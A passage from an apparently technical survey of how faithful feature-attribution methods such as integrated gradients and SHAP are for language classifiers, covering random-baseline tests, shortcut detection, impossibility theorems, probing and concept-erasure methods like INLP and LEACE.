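The implementation may partly explain IG's result. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh used a zero baseline and five steps. They also rescaled the IG scores for the two answers separately before subtracting one from the other, so the resulting scores no longer add up to the difference in output. KernelSHAP was the only other method whose scores they rescaled this way, and it too stayed at chance level on the fine-tuned model.

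The test may also favour gradient length for a reason unrelated to faithfulness. An editor can make "A new film" negative by replacing "new" with "dreadful", even if "new" had no influence on the original prediction. An attribution method can therefore score well by finding places where a different word could change the answer, which is close to what the gradient measures. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh also mention the risk that an editor may flip the label by exploiting the model's own shortcuts.

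### Keeping the amount of text constant

Some measures avoid choosing a cut-off by using the scores as probabilities. A token with a score of 0.9 stays in the text 90 per cent of the time, and otherwise its embedding is replaced with zeros. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, point out that a method can then do well by giving high scores to everything. On long film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B, random scores kept 80 words on average and reached 0.132 on a version of sufficiency in which higher is better, while integrated gradients kept 18 words and reached 0.089.

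Their correction raises every score $s_i$ to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that the average over all $m$ tokens equals a target $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

Scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 keep an average of 1.5 words out of three. Squaring them ($\alpha = 2$) gives 0.81, 0.25 and 0.01, which keep an average of about 1.1 words without changing the ranking. Huang and Chan repeat the comparison for targets from 5 to 95 per cent and take the area under the resulting curve.

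The correction reversed the ranking. Averaged over five datasets, IG now scored 0.504 on sufficiency on Llama, against 0.427 for random scores, and 0.458 against 0.365 on Mistral-7B. On comprehensiveness, IG led on Llama by 0.864 to 0.779, and more than half of that lead came from one dataset of yes-or-no questions. On Mistral, the two tied at 0.499.

Huang and Chan also note that the methods beat random scores only when the test kept or removed more than about half of the text. People reading a heat map usually look at only a few bright words, and for so few words the scores were no better than random ones. Since the test still zeroes embeddings, it is unclear whether the attributions are poor or the model can't do much with the few words left.

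### Beating random words

*ICE* uses random deletions to control for strangeness as well as length. If a text with holes disturbs the model, it should do so whether an attribution method or a coin chose the holes, so the method has to beat random sets of the same size. The paper measures how much of the prediction the chosen words $r$ preserve:

$$\text{NSR} = \frac{s(r) - s(\emptyset)}{s(x) - s(\emptyset)}$$

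Here $s$ is the model's score for its prediction and $\emptyset$ is an empty text. In the paper's example, a classifier gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" 0.78, "gorgeous" and "seductive" alone 0.72, and the empty text 0.50. The full text therefore scores 0.28 above the empty text, and the two words preserve 0.22 of that, or 79 per cent. If they do better than 46 of 50 random pairs, their *win rate* is 92 per cent, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

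The paper tested attention weights and gradients on seven models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Under deletion, 18 of 56 combinations of model, dataset and method had a win rate below 50 per cent, and 14 of those 18 used gradients. Many were close to 50 and only two were below 40, so "worse than random" fits a few cases much better than the rest. In one clear failure, the words selected using gradients for Llama-3.1-8B included "a" but none of the adjectives in the example above.

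Using random sets does not stop the result from depending on how words are deleted. The paper also tested replacing the other words with passages from unrelated texts. For attention weights in Llama-3.2-3B on a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the win rate was 86.4 per cent with deletion and 42.6 per cent with replacement. On long film reviews, the same model's win rate rose from 71.3 per cent with deletion to 91.8 per cent with replacement. A single win rate is therefore hard to interpret unless another method gives a similar one, as happened with Qwen2.5-7B on the sentence task (77.3 and 77.5 per cent).

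The paper tests IG only on BERT, where it did not significantly beat random sets for a single text in any of five datasets. But the test is so strict that IG could have done very well on almost a tenth of the texts and still scored zero. With 100 random sets, the lowest possible p-value is 1/101, and after the paper's correction for testing 500 texts, about 50 of them would have to reach that value before any counted as significant.

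The paper also compared win rates with human judgement, using words that people had marked as justifying each label in the sentence task. For three models, it correlated the win rate with the overlap between these words and the highlighted ones. All six correlations were between −0.02 and 0.03, so a heat map that matched people's reasons was no more likely to pass this test than one that did not. However, win rates are an imperfect measure of faithfulness because they depend so much on the kind of replacement.

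### Testing a suspected shortcut directly

An attribution shows which words mattered in one text. Someone worried about a shortcut usually wants to know whether the model relies on a pattern across many texts, which counterfactual inputs can reveal without any attribution. UNMASK, which Ravuru and Srivastava published in August 2026, automates this test in three stages.

In the first stage, a language model reads training texts without their labels and suggests surface patterns, each written as a short program that returns true or false for any text. A pattern is kept only if statistical tests link it to a particular label and the link holds in a second set of texts. In MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs labelled as entailment, contradiction or neutral, the odds of the contradiction label are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" is present.

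Such a link exists in the data, but the classifier may not have learned it. The second stage therefore tests the classifier on real examples where the pattern is present but its usual label is wrong. If the classifier predicts that label more often on these examples than on examples without the pattern, the pattern moves to the next stage.

In the third stage, GPT-4o edits texts to remove the pattern while keeping the correct label. "The museum never opens on Mondays" might become "The museum is closed on Mondays". The pattern's program confirms that the pattern is gone, and a different language model, Qwen3-32B, checks the label. Ravuru and Srivastava then compute the average change in the probability of the associated label $y$ between each text $x$ and its edited version $x'$:

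$$\Delta p = p(y \mid x') - p(y \mid x)$$

They count the pattern as a shortcut if the probability falls significantly and by more than 0.03.

In all three training runs, BERT relied on nine of ten patterns found in MNLI, and RoBERTa relied on six. The patterns included word overlap between the two sentences, which is correlated with entailment, and negation, which is correlated with contradiction. RoBERTa was unaffected by three of the contradiction patterns that BERT used. Neither model relied on the combination of "always" or "every" in one sentence with "never" or "no" in the other, although it raised the odds of contradiction tenfold in MNLI. A correlation in the training data therefore seems to be weak evidence that a given model relies on it.

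For toxic comments, all ten patterns passed on both models. Several of these were mentions of demographic groups, which researchers also study by swapping the words for one group with those for another. On film reviews, UNMASK found no shortcuts among the 13 patterns that occurred often enough to test. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this, because the patterns were sentiment words, which ought to affect the label. But the edits had to preserve the sentiment, so they could replace "wonderful" only with other praise. The result therefore means only that BERT did not depend on those particular words beyond the sentiment they carry, and an attribution that highlighted "wonderful" could still be right.

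In an audit of 100 accepted edits, 94 left the text's correct label unchanged. If the other 6 per cent changed it, even an accurate classifier would lower its probability for those texts, which could move the average by up to 0.06. Effects barely above the 0.03 threshold are therefore doubtful. By default, the editor also removes all the patterns found in a text together, so each measured effect is an upper limit on what one pattern contributes. UNMASK can only find patterns that can be written as a short program, which excludes topic and style.

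Knowing the shortcuts helped to reduce them. Ravuru and Srivastava used the verified patterns to rebalance BERT's training, and its accuracy rose by 12.6 points to 65 per cent on HANS, a test in which relying on word overlap leads to wrong answers.

### Steering internal features

The same kind of check works inside a model, where changes can't make the text ungrammatical. In an October 2026 study, Xie and Al-Moubayed tested attributions to *features* inside GPT-2 Small. Each feature is one of 32,768 directions that a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network, combines a few at a time to rebuild the hidden states of one layer. The researchers trained probes to predict the sentiment of film reviews from these features, then used IG and SHAP to score each feature's contribution to the probe's output, averaged over many reviews.

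They then *steered* 116 features, one at a time, by increasing a feature's strength at the last token and letting GPT-2 continue. They measured the effect as the change in the logit difference ("wonderful" minus "awful"). The table shows the rank correlation between scores and effects, first ignoring signs and then including them. Asterisks mark results that remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

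| Score for each feature | Size of effect | Direction of effect |
|---|---|---|
| IG and SHAP, linear probe | 0.26* | −0.05 |
| Weight in the linear probe | 0.10 | 0.41* |
| IG, small neural network as probe | 0.28* | −0.05 |
| SHAP, small neural network as probe | 0.28* | −0.16 |

IG and SHAP gave a moderate indication of which features had large effects, but not of whether a feature pushed GPT-2 towards "wonderful" or "awful". The plain probe weights indicated the direction of a feature's effect but not its size.

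The linear probe fails on direction because of how Xie and Al-Moubayed averaged its scores. A feature's average score is its weight times the difference between its mean strength in the test reviews and in the 100 baseline reviews. Both sets come from the same collection, so the difference should be close to zero and its sign mostly due to chance. Multiplying the weight by a nearly random sign destroys the weight's information about direction. Scores for single reviews avoid this problem, and they did track the direction of the effect of removing a feature, though weakly, with average correlations of 0.09 to 0.14.

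The comparison is also indirect, because the attribution scores explain a probe while the steering effects were measured on GPT-2. When the researchers drew ten random samples of 20 features instead of using all 116, no correlation remained significant after correction. IG, SHAP and gradient times input agreed with one another much better (0.42 to 0.80 for the neural probe) than any of them did with the steering effects, so agreement between attribution methods is poor evidence that they are right.

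### What is left for attribution to do

For short texts, there is often no good reason to estimate a word's importance when a researcher can change the word and watch the output. Hase and colleagues compared attribution methods with a crude search that typically tried about 1,000 random sets of words per text and kept whichever scored best. IG did worse than this search on both comprehensiveness and sufficiency in all five datasets of their main comparison. On SNLI, which consists of short sentence pairs, the search reached a comprehensiveness of 85 points and IG reached 43, for models trained on texts with words removed. A single random set would not have beaten IG like this. The search won because it optimised the measure directly, which anyone with the same compute can do.

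Deleting one word at a time misses redundant words, but longer texts have many more combinations to try. A 200-word prompt has 19,900 pairs and 1.3 million triples. On the four datasets with longer texts, LIME scored higher on comprehensiveness than the random search for the models trained on texts with holes. LIME also alters the text, but each run provides some information even when no single deletion is decisive.

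Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) also try to reduce cost in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*. They work with models that users can reach only through a paid interface. They train one network to score how well the model's prompts and responses fit together, then use it to train a second network that selects the prompt sentences behind a chosen part of the answer. After training, an explanation needs no further queries to the model. Rezaee and colleagues call their method observational and its results evidence of possible causes. This caution is reasonable, because a prompt sentence can fit an answer well even if the model didn't use it.

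Attribution can also reveal a cue that nobody thought to test. For example, IG credited the name "charles" in the question classifier, and few people would have suspected that name. To check the attribution, one could replace "charles" with other names in many questions and count how often the predicted answer type changes. If it rarely changes, the high score was a false alarm or a quirk of one question. If it often changes, the replacements are evidence for the shortcut whether or not IG is faithful.

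## What attribution scores cannot tell you, by proof

Replacing "charles" in many questions shows directly how the classifier reacts to the name, whereas a user who has only the attribution scores must infer that reaction. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that such inferences can be no better than guessing for any attribution method that is complete and linear, which includes integrated gradients (IG) and SHAP. The tests with planted cues showed that IG failed on particular models, and the proof shows that no choice of baseline or number of steps can rule out such failures.

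### One score, three slopes

Bilodeau and colleagues start from the user's question, such as whether the output would rise, fall or stay flat if one feature of this input increased slightly. A rejected loan applicant might ask this about their savings. An auditor who suspects that the model uses a feature as a shortcut hopes to find that the output stays flat when that feature increases.

Take three models with a single feature, a baseline of 0 and an input of 2:

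| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 2 | Attribution | Slope at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f(x) = x/2$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | ½ (rising) |
| $g(x) = 2x$ up to 1, then $3 - x$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 (falling) |
| $k(x) = x$ up to 1, then 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 (flat) |

Completeness requires the score of a single feature to equal the change in output, which is 1 in each case. IG gets 1 for $g$ by averaging the slopes, 2 on the first half of the path and −1 on the second, and multiplying the average, ½, by the distance, 2. A user who knows only that the score is 1 can't tell which of the three models produced it.

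To turn this into a theorem, treat the user's decision as a hypothesis test. Let $H_0$ be the models whose output rises near the input and $H_1$ those whose output falls. The user applies some rule $h$, which takes the scores $A(f)$ and returns the probability of concluding "falls". Two numbers describe how well the rule does in the worst case:

$$\text{specificity} = \inf_{f \in H_0} \big[1 - h(A(f))\big], \qquad \text{sensitivity} = \inf_{f \in H_1} h(A(f))$$

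Someone who ignores the scores and says "falls" with probability $p$ has sensitivity $p$ and specificity $1-p$, which add up to 1. The theorem is that no rule based on complete and linear attributions can get the sum above 1.

The table contains the main step of the proof. Since $f$ and $g$ have the same score, the rule must treat them alike. If it outputs "falls" with probability $q$, it is correct for $g$ with probability $q$ and for $f$ with probability $1-q$. The two worst-case probabilities of being correct therefore can't add up to more than 1.

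This requires a class of models flexible enough to behave one way near the input and compensate further away. Neural networks easily qualify. Between 0 and 2, two ReLU units are enough for $g$:

$$g(x) = 2\,\text{ReLU}(x) - 3\,\text{ReLU}(x - 1)$$

SHAP compares the input with an average over background data instead of a single baseline. The construction then has to match more values, but it still works. Suppose half the background data lie at 0 and half at 1. The score under $f$ is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, and it is the same under a function that follows $f$ up to $x = 1$, climbs to 1.5 at $x = 1.5$, and falls back to 1 at $x = 2$.

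Linearity extends the argument to several features. If a model is a sum of one-feature functions, IG gives each feature the change in its own function, so replacing $x/2$ with $g$ in one term changes none of the scores.

The plain gradient does separate the three models. The theorem doesn't apply to it because it isn't complete. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it succeeds on sufficiently local questions, but it can also fail on questions about larger changes to the input. For example, a model that follows $f$ up to $x = 2.1$ and then drops steeply still has a slope of ½ at $x = 2$, although raising $x$ to 3 would lower its output.

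They also tested attribution methods on trained networks. The tasks included finding features that do not affect the output, and *recourse*, which means finding a change to the input that would improve the outcome. IG and SHAP often did little better than guessing, so the methods can fail on trained networks as well as on functions built for a proof.

### Two words that cancel out

The theorem assumes continuous features, an assumption that fits savings better than words. Although a word's embedding can be shifted slightly, a writer can't add slightly more of the word "wonderful" to a review. For text, it is natural to ask whether the output would change if a word were absent.

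If the model has one word, or simply adds up a contribution from each, completeness answers this question exactly, because each score is the change that follows from setting that word to its baseline. The trouble starts when words interact. Consider

$$F(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + x_2 - 2x_1x_2$$

with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1). The output is 0 when both features are absent, 1 when either is present alone, and 0 again when both are present. A crude detector of negative reviews might treat "not" and "bad" this way, reacting to each word separately but not to "not bad".

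On the straight line from the baseline to the input, both features equal $\alpha$, and the slope for each is $1 - 2\alpha$. It starts at 1, ends at −1 and averages zero:

$$\text{IG}_1 = \text{IG}_2 = \int_0^1 (1 - 2\alpha)\, d\alpha = 0$$

Yet removing either word changes the output from 0 to 1. Baseline Shapley also gives both words a score of 0, since adding a word raises the output by 1 if it is added first and lowers it by 1 if it is added second. Any method that satisfies completeness and symmetry must do the same, because symmetry makes the two scores equal and completeness makes them sum to 0. A model that ignores both words and always outputs 0 gets the same scores, so no rule based on these scores can tell whether a model depends on both words or neither.

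Counting also shows the problem. Two words that are each present or absent give four possible outputs, and so three differences from the baseline, but two scores can't record three arbitrary numbers. Ten words give 1,023 differences but only ten scores. The scores must therefore omit some of the model's behaviour, and the axioms determine which part.

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give an example in which SHAP scores an irrelevant feature above the one that determines the output. Their model outputs 1 whenever $x_1 = 1$. If $x_1 = 0$, it outputs −½ when $x_2 = 0$ and 1½ when $x_2 = 1$. At the input (1, 1), $x_1$ fixes the output whatever the value of $x_2$. If all four inputs are equally likely, SHAP gives $x_1$ a score of 0 and $x_2$ a score of 0.25.

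The zero again comes from cancellation. Learning that $x_1 = 1$ raises the expected output from 0.75 to 1 if nothing else is known, but lowers it from 1.25 to 1 if $x_2 = 1$ is already known. Using a fixed baseline doesn't solve this problem. With the baseline (0, 0), Baseline Shapley gives the first feature 0.5 and the second 1.

Létoffé and colleagues call such scores misleading, which is right if the question is which features determine this particular output. But the model does use $x_2$ on other inputs, so a non-zero score is defensible if the question is whether the model uses the feature at all. To fix the problem, they change the quantity that the Shapley formula divides among the features, setting $v(S)$ to 1 if holding the features in $S$ at their current values guarantees the same output, and to 0 otherwise. In the example, the first feature then scores 1 and the second scores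 0. For complex models, they can check the guarantee only on a sample of inputs, so it may not hold for the others.

### How much a well-behaved model helps

An ordinary trained model may be nothing like $g$. If a user knew that the model's output could not change direction so sharply, they could infer more from the same score of 1.

We can make this exact in the one-feature example. Suppose the slope changes by at most $\beta$ per unit of $x$. Over a path of length $d$, the slope at the end then differs from the average slope by at most $\beta d/2$. Here the average is ½ and $d$ is 2, so the slope at the input is at least $\tfrac12 - \beta$. If $\beta$ is below ½, the output must be rising at 2. No such $\beta$ exists for $g$, because its slope jumps from 2 to −1 at a single point, as the slope of any ReLU network can.

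Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, study this dependence in general. They start with a class of functions that might contain the model and keep those that agree with its prediction at the input. An explanation narrows this set to the functions that would have received the same explanation. They call the explanation *informative* if the narrower set has a lower Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the functions in a set can fit random labels.

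The gradient is not informative over the class of all differentiable functions with outputs between −1 and 1. Bending a function in a tiny region around the input can always give it the required gradient without changing its values at the points used to measure complexity. Limiting how steep the functions are doesn't prevent this, but also limiting how fast their slope can change makes the gradient informative, as in the calculation above. SHAP depends on the model's outputs over a much larger region, but it is also uninformative over decision trees of unlimited depth and becomes informative when their depth is limited.

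Günther and colleagues do not analyse IG, but they think it "might behave differently" because its path covers more of the input space. With only one feature, the path doesn't help, because the score and the prediction together determine only the output at the baseline. A sufficiently flexible function can pass through that extra point and still fit other data just as well. Whether the path helps with many features is an open question.

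An explanation also counts as informative if it reduces complexity at all, so it may rule out many functions and still leave both rising and falling ones. For a language model, nobody can give the user a value of $\beta$ small enough to settle whether the function rises or falls over the whole distance from a baseline to a prompt.

### Asking the model instead

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model on relevant inputs. For the three models in the table, the outputs at 1.9 and 2.1 are enough. The output rises from 0.95 to 1.05 for $f$, falls from 1.1 to 0.9 for $g$, and stays at 1 for $k$.

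However, two extra runs can't rule out a spike between them. A guarantee requires a limit on how fast the output changes. Suppose it changes by at most 10 per unit of the feature, and the user cares about the range from 1.9 to 2.1. Running the model every 0.002 takes about 100 evaluations, and the output at any point in between is within 0.01 of the output at the nearest grid point. A grid this fine over ten features would take more than $10^{20}$ evaluations, so a practical method has to sample and accept some chance of error.

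Text can need far fewer queries when the question is about particular words. For the "not bad" detector, two runs, each with one word removed, show that both words matter. The number of queries rises again when the user has no particular words in mind. Querying also doesn't settle what should replace a word, but it measures the effect of a stated change directly, so the user doesn't have to infer behaviour from a score.

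### Why retraining can reverse a ranking

Some users don't ask about one input. They average attribution scores over many inputs and rank the features, in order to report which cues matter most. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, published in May 2026, prove that such a ranking can't have three properties at once when features are correlated:

- It is *faithful* to a model if it places feature $j$ above feature $k$ whenever $j$ has the higher average score in that model.
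- It is *stable* if it stays the same for every model that the training procedure might produce.
- It is *complete* if it puts one feature of every pair above the other, with no ties. This is unrelated to the completeness of IG, where scores add up to the change in output.

Suppose every review from a certain website contains both the site's name and its slogan. One training run might produce a classifier that adds 2 to the logit for the name and 1 for the slogan, and another run might produce one that adds 1 for the name and 2 for the slogan. Both classifiers add 3 to the logit for every such review, so no test on these reviews can distinguish them, but attribution ranks the name first for one and the slogan first for the other.

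The proof needs only a pair of models like this. A complete ranking must put one of the two cues first, for example the name. If the ranking is stable, it puts the name first for both models, so it isn't faithful to the second model, in which the slogan scores higher. Caraker and colleagues checked the proof in Lean, a language for computer-verified mathematics.

The theorem depends almost entirely on the assumption that retraining can reverse the order of two features, known as the *Rashomon property*, so whether it matters in a given case depends on how often such reversals happen. Caraker and colleagues trained 50 tree-based models on measurements of breast tumours. Two measures of size, with a correlation of 0.98, swapped places in 48 per cent of comparisons, close to the maximum of 50. Another pair, with a correlation of 0.82, swapped in only 2 per cent, because one feature was clearly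 more important. In data on consumer loans, they found three correlated pairs and no reversals.

Correlation alone is therefore not enough for reversals, and the features must also be about equally important. How close is unclear, because two simulations in the paper have different results, though both use a correlation of 0.9. In one, the reversal rate is still 40 per cent when the features' true effects differ by 0.5, while in the other the reversals stop at a difference of 0.2. Of 77 public datasets, 52 had at least one correlated pair whose order reversed in more than 10 per cent of 20 models, so the problem is common in tabular data even if it affects only some pairs.

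The proposed workaround gives up completeness. It averages scores over many trained models and reports a tie where the difference is too small to trust. For the two measures of tumour size, averaging over 25 models lowered the reversal rate from 45 to 30 per cent. The paper reports a rate of zero for averages of 50 models, but it had only 50 models, so every average apparently used the same ones. An average also describes what the training procedure tends to produce, and the deployed classifier may differ. If that classifier relies on the slogan, a tie between name and slogan is wrong for it, and its own scores are the right ones to use.

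There is little evidence for language models. Caraker and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT on film reviews with five random seeds and ranked words by the attention they received. The order was unstable for 14.5 per cent of neighbouring token pairs, including "not" and "bad". With five models, a pair passes their 10 per cent threshold if just one model orders it differently, and attention weights are not IG or SHAP scores. Caraker and colleagues call the result preliminary and do not claim that the theorem covers it. It is still a reason for caution with dry runs on a similar model. A dry run can show that a method finds a certain kind of cue, but if two cues usually occur together, the similar model may rely on one and the real model on the other.

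### Questions the theorems do not cover

Under both theorems, an attribution is still an accurate description of what it computes. IG divides the difference between two outputs according to a fixed rule. In sequential IG, each word's total measures the effect of masking that word alone, so a user who wants to know that effect can read it directly from the total.

The first theorem also concerns guarantees over a class of models. A method can fail on the worst pair and still do well on the classifiers people train, as the plain gradient did with planted tokens in BERT. That success is evidence about similar models and similar cues, but a guarantee would require some restriction on how the model can behave elsewhere.

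Searching for cues requires less accuracy from an attribution method than drawing conclusions about them. Suppose one word in a 200-word prompt decides the answer. Five words chosen at random include it 2.5 per cent of the time. A method that ranked it among the top five in a third of prompts would be useless as proof, but someone who replaced each of those five words and reran the model would be about 13 times as likely to find it as someone who tested five random words.

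## How counterfactual probing edits a property inside the model

Counterfactual probing can test whether a model uses a property that no particular word expresses, such as the language of a text or the clause a word belongs to. To change such a property in the hidden states, researchers first have to find it there, usually with a probe.

### What a probe finds

To train the probe, researchers save one layer's hidden states for texts in which they know the property's value. The model's own weights stay fixed. A linear probe computes a score from a hidden state $h$,

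$$\text{score} = w \cdot h + b$$

and predicts one value if the score is positive and the other if it is negative. The vector $w$ is the probe's direction. Moving $h$ along $w$ changes the score, while moving it at right angles to $w$ has no effect.

A probe may recover a property with high accuracy even when the model does not need that property. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Every training example had its main verbs in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. Yet probes recovered tense from these networks about as well as from networks trained on the same amount of ordinary data. For the simplest network, the accuracies were 82.2 and 82.4 per cent, where chance is 50. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors that the networks started with. When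 networks trained on the full data started from random vectors instead, accuracy fell to between 60 and 63 per cent.

A probe can also memorise which label goes with each word. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) gave each word a fixed but meaningless label and trained probes to predict it. A small neural network used as a probe reached 92.8 per cent accuracy on these labels and 97.3 per cent on parts of speech, so memorisation could account for most of its accuracy on parts of speech.

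Sometimes the hidden state has no influence on the output in question. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) describes a probe on OLMo-2-1B that accurately recovered an ideal predictor's estimates about the process behind a sequence, but replacing the entire hidden state failed to steer the output. Editing one property within that state would therefore have been very unlikely to steer it either.

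### Removing a property by projection

If $w$ has length 1, the simplest way to blind a probe is to subtract the part of the hidden state that lies along its direction:

$$h' = h - (w \cdot h)\,w$$

Projecting $h = (-2, 3)$ onto the nullspace of a probe with weights $w = (1, 0)$ gives $(0, 3)$. After this projection, the probe gives every state the same score, so it can't tell them apart.

One projection is often not enough, because a new probe may find the property in another direction. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, therefore proposed iterative nullspace projection (INLP):

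1. Train a linear probe for the property.
2. Project its direction out of all the hidden states.
3. Train a new probe on what remains.
4. Repeat until a new probe does no better than always guessing the most common value.

Suppose each hidden state consists of two numbers. Three Spanish words lie at (1, −1), (1, 1) and (4, 3), and three English words lie at (−1, 1), (−1, −1) and (−4, −3). The gap between the groups is widest along the first number, so a probe that maximises the gap has the direction (1, 0). Projecting out this direction leaves only the second number, which is −1, 1 and 3 for the Spanish words and 1, −1 and −3 for the English words. A new probe that labels positive numbers as Spanish still classifies four of the six words correctly, so INLP needs a second round, which removes the second number too.

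Real hidden states have many more dimensions to spare. Ravfogel and colleagues used INLP to remove gender associations from word vectors in 35 rounds. A linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender fell from 100 to 49.3 per cent, but a small neural network could still recover gender 85 per cent of the time, because INLP removes only what a linear classifier can find.

### Measuring the loss

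*Amnesic Probing* used INLP to remove a property from BERT's last hidden states, then measured how well BERT could still predict each word. If accuracy falls, BERT presumably used the property to make its predictions.

The paper added two controls. Any projection discards information, so the first control removed the same number of random directions. INLP may also remove information correlated with the property, so the second control gave the correct labels back as extra input and retrained the output layer, to see whether the labels alone could make up for the loss.

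The table shows the results for words that were visible in the input, where BERT's original accuracy was 94 per cent. All figures except the number of directions are percentages.

| Property removed | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal | With labels given back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 | 73.8 |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 | 92.7 |
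| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 | 97.3 |
| Type of name | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 | 96.1 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 | 97.0 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 | 96.9 |

Probes could read phrase boundaries well, but removing the boundary information did not hurt the model's performance. Across the six properties, the correlation between probe accuracy and importance was close to zero (0.085). Six properties are too few for a precise estimate, but the phrase-boundary result alone shows that a probe's accuracy on a property is not evidence that the model needs that property.

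The result for grammatical roles, such as subject and object, is much less informative because it provides no evidence that these roles matter more than other information. INLP removed 738 of 768 directions, and removing as many random ones did almost the same damage. When each word was masked and BERT had to predict it from context, accuracy fell from 57 to 4.7 per cent with either kind of removal.

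Removing information about the 12 parts of speech also lowered accuracy on masked words more than random removal did, to 33.3 per cent compared with 54.6. The loss was greatest for function words, with accuracy falling from 78 to 4 per cent on conjunctions but only from 43 to 34 on nouns. In the sentences the researchers inspected, BERT predicted "rotate" instead of "and", and "say" instead of "of". BERT apparently used part-of-speech information to predict a function word where one was needed.

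If removing a property lowers accuracy, that is evidence that the model needs it, but a model can also use a property that makes it less accurate. In version B of the invented sentiment classifier, the logit is $3h_1 - h_2$, where $h_2$ encodes language. Removing language sets $h_2$ to zero and raises the logit of "Una película decente" from −0.4 to 0.6, which corrects the prediction. Accuracy would improve even though language had influenced every score. A search for harmful shortcuts therefore needs to measure how much the predictions change as well as how many are right.

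*Amnesic Probing* measured the change in BERT's predictions with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. Removing information about the 12 parts of speech from the representations of visible words gave a divergence of 3.21, while removing information about phrase boundaries gave 0.01. BERT's output layer therefore made little use of phrase boundaries, whether or not that use improved its predictions, at least in the form that INLP removes.

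### One projection instead of many

INLP can take many rounds because the direction with the widest gap depends mainly on the points at the edge of each group. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, proposed *mean projection*, which uses the difference between the group averages instead:

$$w = \mu^+ - \mu^-$$

The vectors for the six words average (2, 1) for Spanish and (−2, −1) for English, so the difference $w$ is (4, 2), which we rescale to length 1. Projecting it out moves both averages to (0, 0) and leaves one dimension intact, whereas INLP left none. Haghighatkhah and colleagues needed one such projection to remove the gender information that linear classifiers could detect in word vectors, compared with 10 to 15 for INLP. The method is sensitive to outliers because a few extreme points can pull an average away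 from the rest of its group.

*LEACE* (2023) justifies targeting averages by proving that a linear classifier can do no better than a constant guess exactly when every class has the same average hidden state. Equal averages are sufficient because the usual training losses are convex. Convexity means that a classifier's average loss on a class is at least the loss it would have if it gave every member the class's average score. If the average hidden states are equal, that score is the same for every class, so a constant guess does at least as well.

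The LEACE method makes the averages equal with a single formula:

$$r(h) = h - W^{+} P\, W\,(h - \mu)$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of all the hidden states. The matrix $W$ rescales the space so that the states vary equally in every direction, $P$ picks out the directions that correlate with the property, and $W^{+}$ undoes the rescaling. The formula subtracts the result from $h$. Of all the edits that equalise the averages by multiplying the state by a matrix and adding a constant, this one makes the smallest mean squared change.

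The guarantee covers only linear classifiers, but the layers after an edit in the middle of a network are nonlinear. It also concerns the loss, not the number of correct answers. For example, after mean projection the six words lie along a line, with the Spanish words at positions proportional to 3, −1 and −2 and the English words at positions proportional to −3, 1 and 2. Logistic regression, the standard linear classifier, would give each word a 50 per cent chance of being Spanish, but the rule "negative means Spanish" classifies four of the six correctly.

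The newer methods change some of the conclusions about BERT. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment on grammatical roles and both sets of parts of speech. INLP did less damage than random removal for two of the three properties, so it gave no evidence that BERT uses those two. Mean projection and LEACE did more damage than random removal for all three. Removing grammatical roles left accuracy on visible words at 79.5 per cent with mean projection and 86.8 with LEACE, compared with about 94 after random removal. So BERT does seem to use grammatical roles, but much less than the original fall to 7 per cent suggested.

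The choice of method also affects where a property seems to matter. The LEACE paper removed part-of-speech information from one layer of BERT at a time. The effect was largest in layer 6 with INLP, which removed 360 dimensions, and in layer 11 with LEACE, which removed 17.

Because LEACE changes so little, researchers can apply it to every layer of a large model. Removing part-of-speech information this way raised LLaMA-7B's prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while removing random directions left it at 0.69. An older one-step method, SAL, raised it to 3.24, which the paper attributes to SAL damaging other useful information.

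### Pushing a state to a chosen side

Removing a property makes sense only if the property can be absent, which is true of a patient's symptom but not of the language a text is written in. *LIBERTy* (2026), a benchmark for explanations of language models, therefore uses LEACE only on data about symptoms and treats removal as ill-defined for changes of gender or occupation. The alternative is to replace the property's current value with another.

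Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, introduced AlterRep for this purpose. It starts with the directions found by INLP, which are at right angles to one another, and splits the hidden state into parts:

$$h = h^N + \sum_{w} h^w, \qquad h^w = (w \cdot h)\,w$$

The part $h^N$ is what INLP would leave after removing the property, and $h^w$ is the part along one probe's direction $w$. AlterRep keeps $h^N$, gives every other part the desired sign, and multiplies it by a strength $\alpha$:

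$$h^{+} = h^N + \alpha \sum_{w} (-1)^{1 - s(w \cdot h)}\, h^w$$

$$h^{-} = h^N + \alpha \sum_{w} (-1)^{s(w \cdot h)}\, h^w$$

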